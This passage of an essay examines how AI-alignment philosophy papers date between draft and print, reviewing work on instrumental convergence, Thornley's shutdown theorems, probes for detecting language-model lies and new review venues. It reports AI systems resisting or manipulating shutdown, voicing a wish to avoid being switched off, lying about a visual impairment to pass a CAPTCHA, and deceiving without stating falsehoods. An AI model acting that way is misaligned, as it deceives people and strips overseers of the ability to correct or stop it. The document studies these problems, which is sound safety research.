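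The paper had already discussed this as the delay objection. It answers that agents normally must not deprive themselves of the means they will need later, but that the goal itself is an exception. Once Marian has lost the goal, an unpainted wall is no longer a failure by her standards. The critic replied that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent later counts as having failed.

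I think the critic is right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, because the wall stays unpainted whether or not she still cares about it. The paper's answer works better if her goal is to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, but that is an odd goal for someone who wants to paint a wall.

Another commenter expressed a similar distinction in mathematical terms. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world on day *t*, *V*₀ the value that the AI's present goal assigns to it, and *V*ₜ the value assigned by the goal it will have on that day. An AI could try to maximise the expected value of either of these sums:

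∑ *V*₀(*s*ₜ) or ∑ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)

Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can make either ten paperclips or ten cakes a day for two days. After the first day, it can change its goal to making cakes or to a goal so easy that the AI scores 1,000 points a day for doing nothing.

| Goal on the second day | Total by the present goal (*V*₀) | Total by each day's goal (*V*ₜ) |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 20 | 20 |
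| Cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Something very easy | 10 | 1,010 |

An AI that makes paperclips and judges the future by its present goal will keep making them. An AI that judges each day by that day's goal doesn't mind switching to making cakes, but it would much prefer to switch to a very easy goal. The commenter knew of no satisfactory formula for an AI that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

Southan answered that the paper was not about particular utility functions and did not predict what an AI would do. In his view, giving up a goal need not satisfy anything, and it is permissible because it leaves none of the agent's remaining goals unsatisfied. This position is consistent but gives little reassurance to anyone who expects developers to build AIs that judge the future by the goals they currently have.

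The commenter did expect this, partly because humans are roughly like that and current AIs seem to be a bit like that too. Southan found the argument plausible but said it was a different argument from the paper's. Proponents of instrumental convergence want their argument to cover any likely superintelligence, including one quite unlike today's AIs. The remark about current AIs is a model-dependent premise, which the paper doesn't use.

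The thread also improved some of the objections. Seth Herd first criticised the argument based on the abstract and saw no reason to read the paper. After Southan pointed him to two sections, he decided the real question was whether something can be a goal if the agent has no desire to achieve it. Southan agreed that this needed more work and was already writing another paper about it.

A commenter also mentioned an earlier paper on self-modifying agents by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter. It concludes that an agent will resist having its goal changed if it judges the future by its current goal. Southan had not known about the paper. A philosophy referee might easily have missed it too, because it comes from AI research.

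The discussion began about four weeks after the article went online, though it is unclear how many days each objection took to arrive. Waiting until acceptance had kept forum posts from revealing the authors' names to referees, but the comments then came too late to change the refereed text, so the authors could use them only in later work. Gallow (2023), by contrast, had posted *Instrumental Convergence?* on the Forum as a draft, expressly to get feedback.

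Herd complained that the title and abstract did not describe the argument properly, and Southan partly agreed. After the journal asked for revisions, Southan's supervisor convinced him that timing was not the real issue. He changed the argument but kept the title, because he feared the journal might treat a retitled paper as a new submission. He later thought this might have been too cautious. By the time Herd suggested a better abstract, it was too late to change it.

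Herd offered to help with the next paper, preferably before Southan had finished a draft. The philosopher would also benefit from early criticism. Posting a short version of the objection about counting goals before writing the full paper would let critics influence the argument while it is still easy to change, but it would also make it harder to stay anonymous at a journal.

### How much attention posts receive

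The same announcement got a long discussion on LessWrong but no comments on the EA Forum, where it had 18 karma. With the vote weights described above, three people could have produced that score.

GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong, lists LessWrong posts with their comment counts. The lists that include *GiveCalc* (2025) and *Speciesquest 2026* give counts for sixteen posts from 1, 2 and 31 December 2025. These posts had 100 comments in total, 55 of them on just two posts. Twelve posts had five comments or fewer, including a small study of the inner workings of language models, which had none.

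The most popular posts get many more comments. Six of the highest-scoring posts of that month had between 34 and 147 comments, and Yudkowsky's *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) had the most. An author who looks only at famous posts will therefore expect far more discussion than most people get.

These counts cover posts on all subjects, and some posts may have gained comments later. The counts also don't measure quality, and one careful objection can be more useful than many trivial comments. Neither LessWrong nor the Forum seems to publish figures on how soon a post gets its first comment or how many posts experts read. The closest substitute is an early count in the list that includes *Energy and Ingenuity* (2025), where seven of eight posts from 19 December had no comments and the other had 16. The philosopher can be sure that a post will appear the day it is submitted,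 but may wait much longer for a useful reply.

The founders of the Alignment journal call feedback on forums and preprints "extremely uneven", and say that only the most popular work reliably gets a deep expert review. They have an interest in saying so, but the comment counts are consistent with their claim. A journal that sends a paper to referees at least asks particular people to read all of it. Forum readers can easily comment without reading the paper, as Herd did at first, but he became a useful critic once he had read the relevant parts.

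Universities also treat forum review as informal, so an expert who spends a day finding the flaw in an argument usually gets no professional credit for it. The researcher who complained about membership did not want a review of interpretability research to appear only on LessWrong, because newcomers would take it for a site about rationality. The same researcher reported that candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in job talks. That may be less true now, but a hiring committee still has no easy way to tell a well-tested post from a merely popular one.

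A journal article is easier for other academics to recognise and cite. In June 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cited Southan and colleagues among the critics of the standard argument that AIs would resist being switched off. Readers who follow that reference will find the published article, but not the objections raised on LessWrong after it came out.

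## How one set of alignment papers aged between draft and print

An argument about AI can go out of date while referees are still reading it. A special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety shows how badly this affects philosophy papers. Contributors wrote most of it when ChatGPT was about a year old. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed the call for papers on 20 June 2023, with a deadline of 1 November. The issue (volume 182, number 7) is dated July 2025.

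Five of its articles rely on facts about AI to very different degrees. Two are mostly mathematics. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024) calculates what an AI with random goals would do, and *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves theorems about agents that humans can switch off. *Two types of AI existential risk* (Kasirzadeh 2025) distinguishes sudden from gradual catastrophes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023) bases part of its case on experiments on language models. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, and relies most on trends in research and computing.

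### When readers and referees had finished waiting

| Paper | First public draft | Accepted | Online date | Issue date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow | 14 June 2023 | by 6 April 2024 | 6 April 2024 | July 2025 |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 30 June 2023 | 2024 or earlier | 2024 | July 2025 |
| Thornley | 24 October 2023 | 8 April 2024 | 19 June 2024 | July 2025 |
| Kasirzadeh | 15 January 2024 | probably by 17 January 2025 | 30 March 2025 | July 2025 |
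| Thorstad | uncertain | 16 March 2024 | 10 May 2024 | July 2025 |

Gallow's acceptance date is the latest possible one, since a journal has to accept an article before publishing it. Kasirzadeh's is inferred from the version uploaded to arXiv on 17 January 2025, which has a note calling it an article for *Philosophical Studies*. Thorstad presented his paper at the Australian National University and the Global Priorities Institute, so some philosophers knew the argument before publication, but the date of his first public draft is uncertain.

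Anybody could read the arguments in the other four papers from the day the drafts went up, but journal approval took much longer. Thornley waited 167 days for it, Gallow at most 297, and Kasirzadeh probably about a year. This didn't delay readers who trusted their own judgement, but it did delay hiring committees and policymakers who wanted to know whether experts had checked the argument.

An argument may change between draft and publication. Gallow's Alignment Forum draft has a different title from the accepted manuscript, but the abstract and opening sections are almost identical. Kasirzadeh's arXiv file nearly doubled in size between February 2024 and January 2025, which suggests heavy revision. Thornley updated his paper on arXiv one day after acceptance, so readers probably had the finished text ten weeks before the journal put it online.

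The issue is dated July 2025, by which time the articles by Gallow, Thornley and Thorstad had been on the journal's site for 12 to 15 months. The journal may have held the issue for slower papers, such as Kasirzadeh's, which went online only three months before the issue date. The "recent examples" of AI misbehaviour in Thornley's article all date from 2023.

These papers had some advantages over an ordinary submission. The deadline gave authors a reason to finish and the journal a reason to review promptly. The journal accepted Thorstad's paper 136 days after the deadline and Thornley's after 159, which is fast for a journal, although either author may have submitted early, in which case the review took longer. The guest editors, Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, also knew the field and presumably knew whom to ask for reports.

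The guest editors also knew many of the authors. CAIS had run a fellowship for philosophers in 2023, and Kirk-Giannini was one of the fellows. The catalogue of the Dutch national library, Digitale Bibliotheek, lists 22 articles in the issue, eight of which have a fellow as first author. Gallow thanks both guest editors for conversations and feedback on his paper. The fellows had also shared early work on LessWrong in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts posted for comment. Authors outside this group could not count on the editors already understanding their arguments.

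Nobody outside the journal can see the papers it rejected. Some may have relied on claims about chatbots that proved false when new models came out during review. If so, the published papers would make philosophy look more durable than it is. Other authors may have missed the deadline and spent two more years trying other journals. One special issue therefore isn't enough to estimate how long alignment papers usually take or how often they go out of date. It is more useful for finding out which parts of an argument age.

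### How much AI changes during a delay

METR, which measures what AI models can do, estimates their progress from the length of the tasks they complete, which mostly involve software. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

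If the trend continues, a delay of *t* months multiplies the length by:

2^(*t* / 3.6)

An 18-month delay contains five doublings, which is a 32-fold increase. If a model could do an hour's work when an author submitted a paper, its successor could do 32 hours' work, or about four working days, when the paper came out. The table applies the same formula to other delays.

| Delay | Months | Growth in task length |
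|---|---|---|
| Average external review at a philosophy journal | 3.1 | 1.8 times |
| Thornley, draft to acceptance | 5.5 | 2.9 times |
| Gallow, draft to online date | 9.8 | 6.5 times |
| Kasirzadeh, draft to online date | 14.5 | 16 times |
| Gallow, draft to issue date | 24.6 | about 110 times |

METR measured this rate after the five papers had come out, so the table shows the effect of similar delays on a paper submitted now. The result also depends heavily on the rate. METR put the length at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, the length would grow about 19-fold in 18 months. METR used new and harder tasks for the later figure, so the two lengths are not strictly comparable.

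Even a factor of 32 leaves many arguments unaffected, because it matters only if one of their premises changes from true to false. Definitions, theorems and conditional claims of the form "if an agent is like this, it will do that" are model-independent, meaning they stay true or false whatever companies release. The claim that real AI systems fit the "if" part is model-dependent. Most papers on alignment contain both kinds of premise.

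Model-dependent premises differ in how soon they are likely to fail. Suppose an author writes today that no public model can complete a task of *T* hours half the time. With the current length at 27 hours, the claim should remain true for this many months:

3.6 × log₂(*T* / 27)

A claim about a month's work, or 160 hours, would stay true for about nine months, so it would probably be false before most philosophy journals had published it. A claim about a year's work, or 2,000 hours, would stay true for about 22 months. An author who needs only the claim about a year's work can make the paper last more than twice as long by claiming nothing stronger.

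### Gallow on random goals

Gallow's paper and the philosopher's objection to counting goals address the same claim. Nick Bostrom, who made the claim famous, argued that a superintelligent AI would probably pursue survival, stable goals, self-improvement and resources because they are useful. Gallow answers that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

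He then imagines Sia, a superintelligence whose desires are unknown. For every way *w* that the world could turn out, a number *D*(*w*) measures how well it would satisfy her. Gallow treats these numbers as random. They all have the same average, they are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and learning one tells you nothing about the others. Let *a*(*w*) be the probability that act A leads to world *w*, and *b*(*w*) the probability that act B does. Sia prefers A if this sum is positive:

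*Z* = ∑ [*a*(*w*) − *b*(*w*)] × *D*(*w*)

Since every *D*(*w*) is symmetric around the same average, *Z* is symmetric around zero. Sia is therefore just as likely to prefer B as A, even if A gives her a supercomputer and B switches her off. The world can go on in many ways without Sia, and a random set of desires is as likely to favour those worlds as the ones in which she survives.

Some biases do appear when there are more options. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, B and C each lead to one of two worlds with equal probability, and no two acts can lead to the same world. If the values Sia places on the worlds are drawn at random from a normal distribution, A is Sia's favourite 37% of the time, and B and C about 32% each. The average of two random values tends to be less extreme than a single value, so A is more likely than either B or C to rank first, and also more likely to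 rank last.

Gallow finds a similar bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. If one door leads to a single outcome and another lets Sia choose between two, her favourite outcome is behind the second door two times out of three. He also finds a bias towards keeping her present desires, but no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. He concludes that these results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

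None of this mathematics depends on how any existing AI behaves, but whether it applies to a real AI is a separate question. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have desires, and that without careful planning we should treat them as random. He admits that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. The philosopher who objects to counting goals would make this the main point.

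Evidence from new models could settle much of that question without affecting the theorems. If developers found that training reliably gave models the desires they intended, Gallow's calculation would no longer describe those models. If training often produced a desire for power, the danger would be greater than if desires were random. Gallow ends the introduction by asking for "less speculation and more careful empirical work", which is good advice but means that readers can't learn from the paper how dangerous any particular AI will be.

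The most direct challenge to Gallow's results since then has come from philosophy. Gallow agreed with Bostrom that Sia would tend to preserve her desires, but Southan and colleagues argued in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require her to do so. Their argument would have been just as sound or unsound in 2023, so a quicker journal could not have prevented this challenge.

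### Thornley on switching an AI off

Thornley wants to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does useful work. His theorems show why this is difficult. In the simplest case, the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Afterwards, the agent either shuts down or keeps running.

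Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that people will press the button if it does nothing. It can reduce the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If it values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, the expected values are:

- 7 for leaving the button alone
- 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 for trying to prevent the pressing
- 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for trying to cause it

An agent that values the button staying unpressed more highly will try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent that values its being pressed more highly will try to make them press it. Thornley's First Theorem extends this to a wider class of agents, including some whose preferences can't be represented by numerical values. He assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.

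An agent with no preference about the button would have no reason to interfere with it. The Second Theorem suggests that such agents are hard to build, because an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other.

The Third Theorem concerns patience. Patient agents are better at long projects, but they will also give up more to control the shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns one point each day it is running, and can raise its chance of staying on from 50% to 90% by giving up some points today. If it cares half as much about each day as about the day before, all its future days together are worth one point, so it will give up at most 0.4 points. If it discounts each day by only 1%, they are worth 99 points, and it will give up almost 40.

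No new AI model can overturn these theorems. If a company releases an agent that always leaves its button alone, the agent either lacks the relevant preference or violates one of Thornley's conditions. Learning which of these is true would help other developers, and that is partly why Thornley offers the theorems. He suggests asking, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether this would make the agent safer. He found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

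The reasons for caring about the theorems do depend on models. Thornley writes in the introduction that companies are trying to build agents that understand the wider world and pursue goals in it. As evidence, Thornley cites language models that said they wanted to avoid shutdown because it would prevent them from achieving their goals, agents that could find passwords in a computer's files or make phone calls, and an agent that told a person it had a visual impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA. This evidence is from 2022 and 2023, so it was old by July 2025.

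However, the premise it supported is now stronger. Thornley expected agents to become more capable, and METR's figures show that they did. Longer tasks probably also require agents to give more weight to later results, and this kind of patience is a danger according to the Third Theorem. METR's figures don't measure whether newer models would resist being switched off, but more models now have the abilities that would make resistance a problem.

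The theorems could also become less important, though they would still be correct. Thornley turned to shutdown buttons because training an AI to always do what people want had proved difficult. If developers learned to do that reliably, the AI would shut down whenever they wanted, and nobody would need a separate solution.

### Kasirzadeh on gradual catastrophe

Many accounts of existential risk describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. Kasirzadeh calls these risks decisive and contrasts them with accumulative risks, which come from many smaller disruptions. Society may survive each disruption, but together they gradually damage political and economic institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

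Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10. Each year, AI-related damage to its institutions lowers this limit by 1, and repairs raise it by 0.5. A shock of 6 would be harmless today but fatal in nine years, when the limit has fallen to 5.5. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss most of the cause. If repairs kept up with the damage, the limit would never fall and the accumulative risk would disappear.

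The distinction itself doesn't depend on any particular model. Whether accumulative risk is real depends on whether AI is causing this sort of damage, whether problems in one area make others worse, and whether institutions recover in time. New models can affect all three, though usually through years of use rather than at release. A single cyberattack or wave of fake videos would not settle whether the damage is accumulating, so the hypothesis is harder to refute than a claim about what chatbots can do. This makes the paper slower to go out of date, but it should also make readers cautious about it.

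Kasirzadeh hopes the distinction can reconcile people who worry about AI's present harms with those who worry about extinction, since present harms could lead to extinction. Other philosophers have found it useful. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, relies on it to argue that a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne considers too few ways AI could threaten humanity. A paper can be useful in this way whether or not society is being weakened.

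### Levinstein and Herrmann on lie detectors

If researchers could tell what a language model believes from its internal activity, they could catch it lying. They try to do this with probes, small programs that use the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence to estimate whether the sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe and argued that neither was likely to work.

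One kind of probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, learns from sentences that people have labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann checked whether such probes still worked on negated sentences, since anything that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The probes failed to generalise even in basic ways like this. There is also a conceptual problem with labels. A probe may learn to detect popular sentences rather than true ones, because most of the true sentences in a training set are ones that many people believe or have written down.

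The other kind, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes a sentence and its negation and gives them probabilities *p* and *q*. Training rewards the probe for making this quantity small:

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when the probe gives one of them a probability of zero. But both terms are also zero for a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one, regardless of which sentences are true.

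Burns and colleagues had adjusted the data to stop probes from separating sentences by whether they were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann found that, on their data, this did not work for the more complex probes, which consistently learned to detect negation. It did work for simpler probes, but those learned other patterns that scored well and had nothing to do with truth.

The test results are the most obviously model-dependent part of the five papers. According to the authors' forum post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the results came from LLaMA 30b, which Meta released in February 2023. Few people still cared about that model when the issue appeared. The formula's weakness does not depend on the model, because a probe that detects negation will always get a perfect score.

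Such probes might still work on some future models. In a note to the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann accept that if a model represented truth clearly enough, a probe might happen to find it, and they call this a highly empirical question. The mathematics shows that a good score doesn't prove a probe has succeeded, but the prediction that probes will fail still depends partly on what is inside the model.

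Later tests have had mixed results. *Did you lie*, another study of lie detectors, reports that they work better on more capable models when the models are simply told to lie. The researchers also trained 13 models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. On these models, every detector based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. The researchers concluded that existing detectors could not support confident claims about when a model is lying.

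The title of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper has therefore held up better than its experiments. Anyone who generalized from its LLaMA 30b results to all later models would have underestimated how well detectors can catch lies that models are told to tell. But readers would still have been right to distrust a probe because it may have found the wrong pattern.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. A seller who says that a car has had only one owner, but not that the owner crashed it, deceives the buyer in this way. Even a probe that detected every false statement would miss this kind of deception. The meaning of "lie" already implies that such deception is possible, but it took an experiment to show that current models were capable of it.

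Review also changed how the authors presented their work. In the preprint, they began with the experiments and then asked whether language models could have beliefs at all. In the journal version, they begin with that question and describe the experiments as a move "from the armchair to the desk chair." The new order suits philosophers and puts the experiments, which were ageing fastest, further back.

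### Thorstad on explosive growth

The singularity hypothesis holds that once AI can improve itself, its intelligence will grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. Thorstad doubts this for several reasons. Such a strong claim needs strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and growth can run into physical limits. A single slow step can also limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of the process became instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the process would be only ten times faster.

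He applies these doubts to a model of Bostrom's, in which intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose effort is proportional to *I*, because the AI does the work, and difficulty is proportional to *I* raised to some power *n*. Then, for some constant *k*:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^(1 − *n*)

If the difficulty of improvement stays constant (*n* = 0), intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence (*n* = 1), growth is linear. Bostrom assumes that improvement gets easier (*n* = −1), in which case intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

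Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He reasoned that if AI doubles in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, improving it must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. By 2014, it took 18 times as much research to keep Moore's law going as it had in 1971. He adds that transistor counts grew about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

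His premise most open to challenge is that exponential growth in computing power brings at best linear growth in performance. He cites a study that found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. He invited defenders of the singularity to suggest measures that grow exponentially, but wrote that "so far, no plausible metrics have been provided."

METR's measure of task length is one such metric. Thorstad pointed out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Task length doubles every 3.6 months, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take three years. Anyone revising the paper now would have to remove the sentence about missing metrics or explain why task length does not count.

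There is a case for not counting it, because whether growth is linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. The steady rise in ratings that Thorstad calls linear is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Similarly, METR's exponential trend becomes a straight line if one counts doublings instead of hours. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so data alone can't settle this part of the dispute. But the dependence on scale does weaken Thorstad's argument, which relied on the linear scale being the natural one.

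Thorstad's objection to Bostrom also applies to METR's trend. AI companies have greatly increased their spending on researchers and computing power, so rapid progress does not prove that progress is getting easier. Growth with a constant doubling time is also slower than the growth in Bostrom's model, where each doubling takes less time than the last.

Evidence from 2026 gives less support to Thorstad's suggestion that software may be close to its limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities. If so, the slowdown in Moore's law matters less than Thorstad thought. But Kaplan also described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it could still be a bottleneck.

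The evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If those changes took as long as before and the rest took no time, the work would be only 1.14 times as fast, which is the sort of bottleneck Thorstad described. AI presumably speeds up the 88% as well, so the real gain may be larger. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

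Thorstad's opponents have also made their position easier to defend. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for AI safety and faces much less serious objections. Their argument for the weak version does not depend on the latest models, though they also defend the strong version with data on progress in machine learning. They posted the paper for comments before trying to publish it in a journal.

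Peer review did make Thorstad's paper more current in one respect. A referee pressed him to discuss scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decrease as developers use more data and computing power. He added a note arguing that these laws fall short of the growth the singularity requires. But referees can only ask about existing evidence, and the journal accepted the paper a year before the models METR tested could do an hour's work.

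Thorstad's general warning about extending trends has lasted better than his claims about computers. He mentions a 1960 model that extrapolated human population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. METR's trend could level off too, but nobody can tell from the trend itself whether it will do so before AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

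## New venues that try to combine speed with careful review

Philosophy journals have experts review each argument, but this takes months. Forums publish posts immediately, with no guarantee that an expert will read them. Since 2024, a group of alignment researchers has tried to avoid both problems, first with a conference's proceedings and then with a journal. Philosophers have meanwhile founded a journal that publishes critics' replies to some of its articles.

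### The ILIAD proceedings

ILIAD is a series of alignment conferences with a mathematical focus. About 120 people attended the first, in late August and early September 2024, and the organisers decided to publish reviewed papers from it. They released nine at the end of April 2025. By their own count, this took more than eight months. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) wrote in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that it should take two months at most.

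The editors blamed their own organisation. They had little experience of peer review, and the proceedings were a burden on top of their main work. They asked each author to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often reviewed papers outside their expertise. The editors also found it hard to hold every paper to the same standard. Beforehand, they had worried most that too few people would submit, but they received enough papers and were happy with the quality.

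In 2024, the BJPS took an average of 71 days to reject a paper with referees' reports. That figure leaves out revision and production, which are included in the eight months for the first ILIAD proceedings, but the proceedings were still no faster than a good philosophy journal. A small group of enthusiasts can also be slow if nobody has time to manage the reviews.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, the editors aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They offered referees $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, with another $100 for the referee who wrote a summary for readers. Papers were due on 25 June 2025, two months before the conference opened, and ILIAD planned to invite authors to give talks if their papers were provisionally accepted.

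According to the Alignment journal's later account, referees sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. The editors wondered whether to tie payment to the whole exchange, though they could not separate the effect of money from that of the conference deadline. The deadline seems more likely to explain the pattern, because ODYSSEY's payments included no bonus for speed and the organisers had still not paid anyone by April 2026.

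Slow follow-up is a particular problem for conceptual arguments. For example, a referee may think an objection about counting goals concerns how many goals are possible, when it concerns how likely training is to produce them. The first report may then be useless, and the author needs a quick second exchange to clear up the misunderstanding.

### How the Alignment Journal reviews a paper

Riedel now manages the Alignment Journal with Dan MacKinlay. The plans they published in April 2026 were explicitly tentative. In early September they announced an initial scope and submission rules and began inviting papers. They opened submissions to everyone in October as planned, which MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on the 22nd.

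| | Tentative plan, April 2026 | Position by 22 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name | Referees know it | Authors must post a named preprint |
| Referees' names | Secret during review, normally public after acceptance | Launch post lists "attributed" review as a key innovation |
| Payment | Roughly $500 to $2,000 per review | Referees receive payment, with a bonus for early reports |
| Summary by a referee | One to three paragraphs with each accepted paper | Every published paper has a "review summary" |
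| Publication elsewhere | Probably forbidden | Forbidden, except for much shorter earlier versions |

The author must first post the paper under their own name on arXiv, PhilPapers or one of three other servers. Since arXiv does not accept position papers in computer science before peer review, the journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server refuses. A philosopher could avoid the problem by posting to PhilArchive, PhilPapers' own repository.

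A senior editor usually recruits an action editor, who leads the review much as an area chair does at a conference. Papers that pass the editors' screening appear on the journal's home page, where researchers can volunteer to referee them. The editors plan to judge these volunteers by their expertise, as they would any other referee, and to invite at most one of the referees an author suggests.

Under the April plan, referees know the author's name but stay anonymous themselves. They discuss the paper with the author in private, in a format closer to a moderated forum than an exchange of formal letters. A referee can also ask a question before writing the first report, so the philosopher could clear up a misreading of "most goals" within days.

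If the editors accept the paper, one referee writes a summary for potential readers, covering its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, and they can withdraw the paper if they find it unacceptable and nobody can agree on better wording. The journal then publishes the referees' names unless an editor grants an exception. If the editors reject the paper, the referees stay anonymous, but authors may make the discussion public.

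These naming rules could discourage referees from recommending acceptance, because a referee who recommends a flawed paper may have to defend that judgement in public, while one who gets a good paper rejected remains anonymous. The editors acknowledge that this anonymity could protect a referee who acts unfairly. The author can at least publish the discussion to show that the referee's reasons were bad.

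ODYSSEY produced several of these summaries. Daniel Herrmann, who co-wrote the paper on lie detectors in the *Philosophical Studies* issue, wrote one for a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent has reason to modify itself. Herrmann explained that Demski defines a fair decision problem and proves two main theorems, but warned that the mathematics is dense, the assumptions are strong and some readers may find the proofs anticlimactic. Readers could not have learned any of this from the acceptance alone. The organisers had feared quarrels between authors and referees over the summaries' wording, but there were very few.

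One risk is that the referee will simply repeat their first report, including objections the author has since answered. An editor might give a more neutral account of the discussion. The journal prefers referees because they have studied the paper more closely and because it pays them but not its editors.

### Named authors

The journal's editors call hiding authors' names "hopeless" now that preprints are common and language models can guess who wrote a paper. It is hopeless at this journal, because authors must post a named preprint, but at other venues anonymity still works more often than not. In experiments, referees have favoured famous authors, so unknown authors will probably be at some disadvantage at this journal.

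Self-nomination could add to the disadvantage, because volunteers may prefer to review papers by famous authors. The journal's home page lists papers by title and abstract, without authors' names, but volunteers can find the names by looking up the preprint. The editors can correct for this by inviting referees themselves, if they notice which papers attract no volunteers.

Public listing also makes rejection partly visible, since readers can work out that a paper was under review and never appeared. The editors reply that several machine learning conferences already make rejections public, and that most comments they have received on the idea are favourable. A graduate student who also wants to try a triple-anonymous philosophy journal would do better to submit there first, because a named preprint and a public listing may leave little anonymity to protect.

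### A scope rule about deleted models

The Alignment Journal's scope rule addresses the problem of arguments that go out of date. Each paper should make a claim whose significance survives "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Examples include theorems, impossibility results and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they support or test such a claim.

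The objection about counting goals would pass because it doesn't depend on any existing chatbot. "Most goals" means nothing until someone says how to count goals. The philosopher's remark that current chatbots show little sign of seeking power would fail as a paper's main claim but could remain as an illustration.

Most of the papers from the *Philosophical Studies* issue discussed earlier would probably pass too, since their main claims do not depend on any one model. But the journal might decline Kasirzadeh's paper on gradual catastrophe because it is currently unlikely to review work on the societal impacts, ethics or governance of AI.

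Some premises could pass the test and still go out of date. Thorstad's remark that nobody had proposed a plausible measure of exponential progress would have passed because it didn't depend on any single model, but METR's figures later made it outdated. The test is more reliable for claims about one named system than for claims about the whole field, so referees still need to ask which premises the next few releases could overturn.

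A paper within the scope must also meet the criteria of correctness, insight and value. Value means that the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Correctness requires arguments to be sound and authors to mention serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract. Referees can usually agree on whether a proof works, but philosophers often disagree about whether an argument is sound even after a long discussion, as Southan and a critic did over whether Marian was irrational not to press the button. The editors may therefore need to accept some arguments that one competent referee rejects.

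The editors were hesitant about philosophy at first. When a reader asked whether they would consider very speculative work, including ideas not yet clear to the author, Riedel answered that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for it. He also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish work judged by less objective standards, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". He thought separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers might help, but expected them to be difficult to get right.

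Riedel added that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and suggested that supporters of philosophy list papers the journal should be willing to publish. The scope announced in September partly accommodates those supporters. It covers decision theory and moral philosophy, including metaethics, and the senior editors include the philosopher Seth Lazar.

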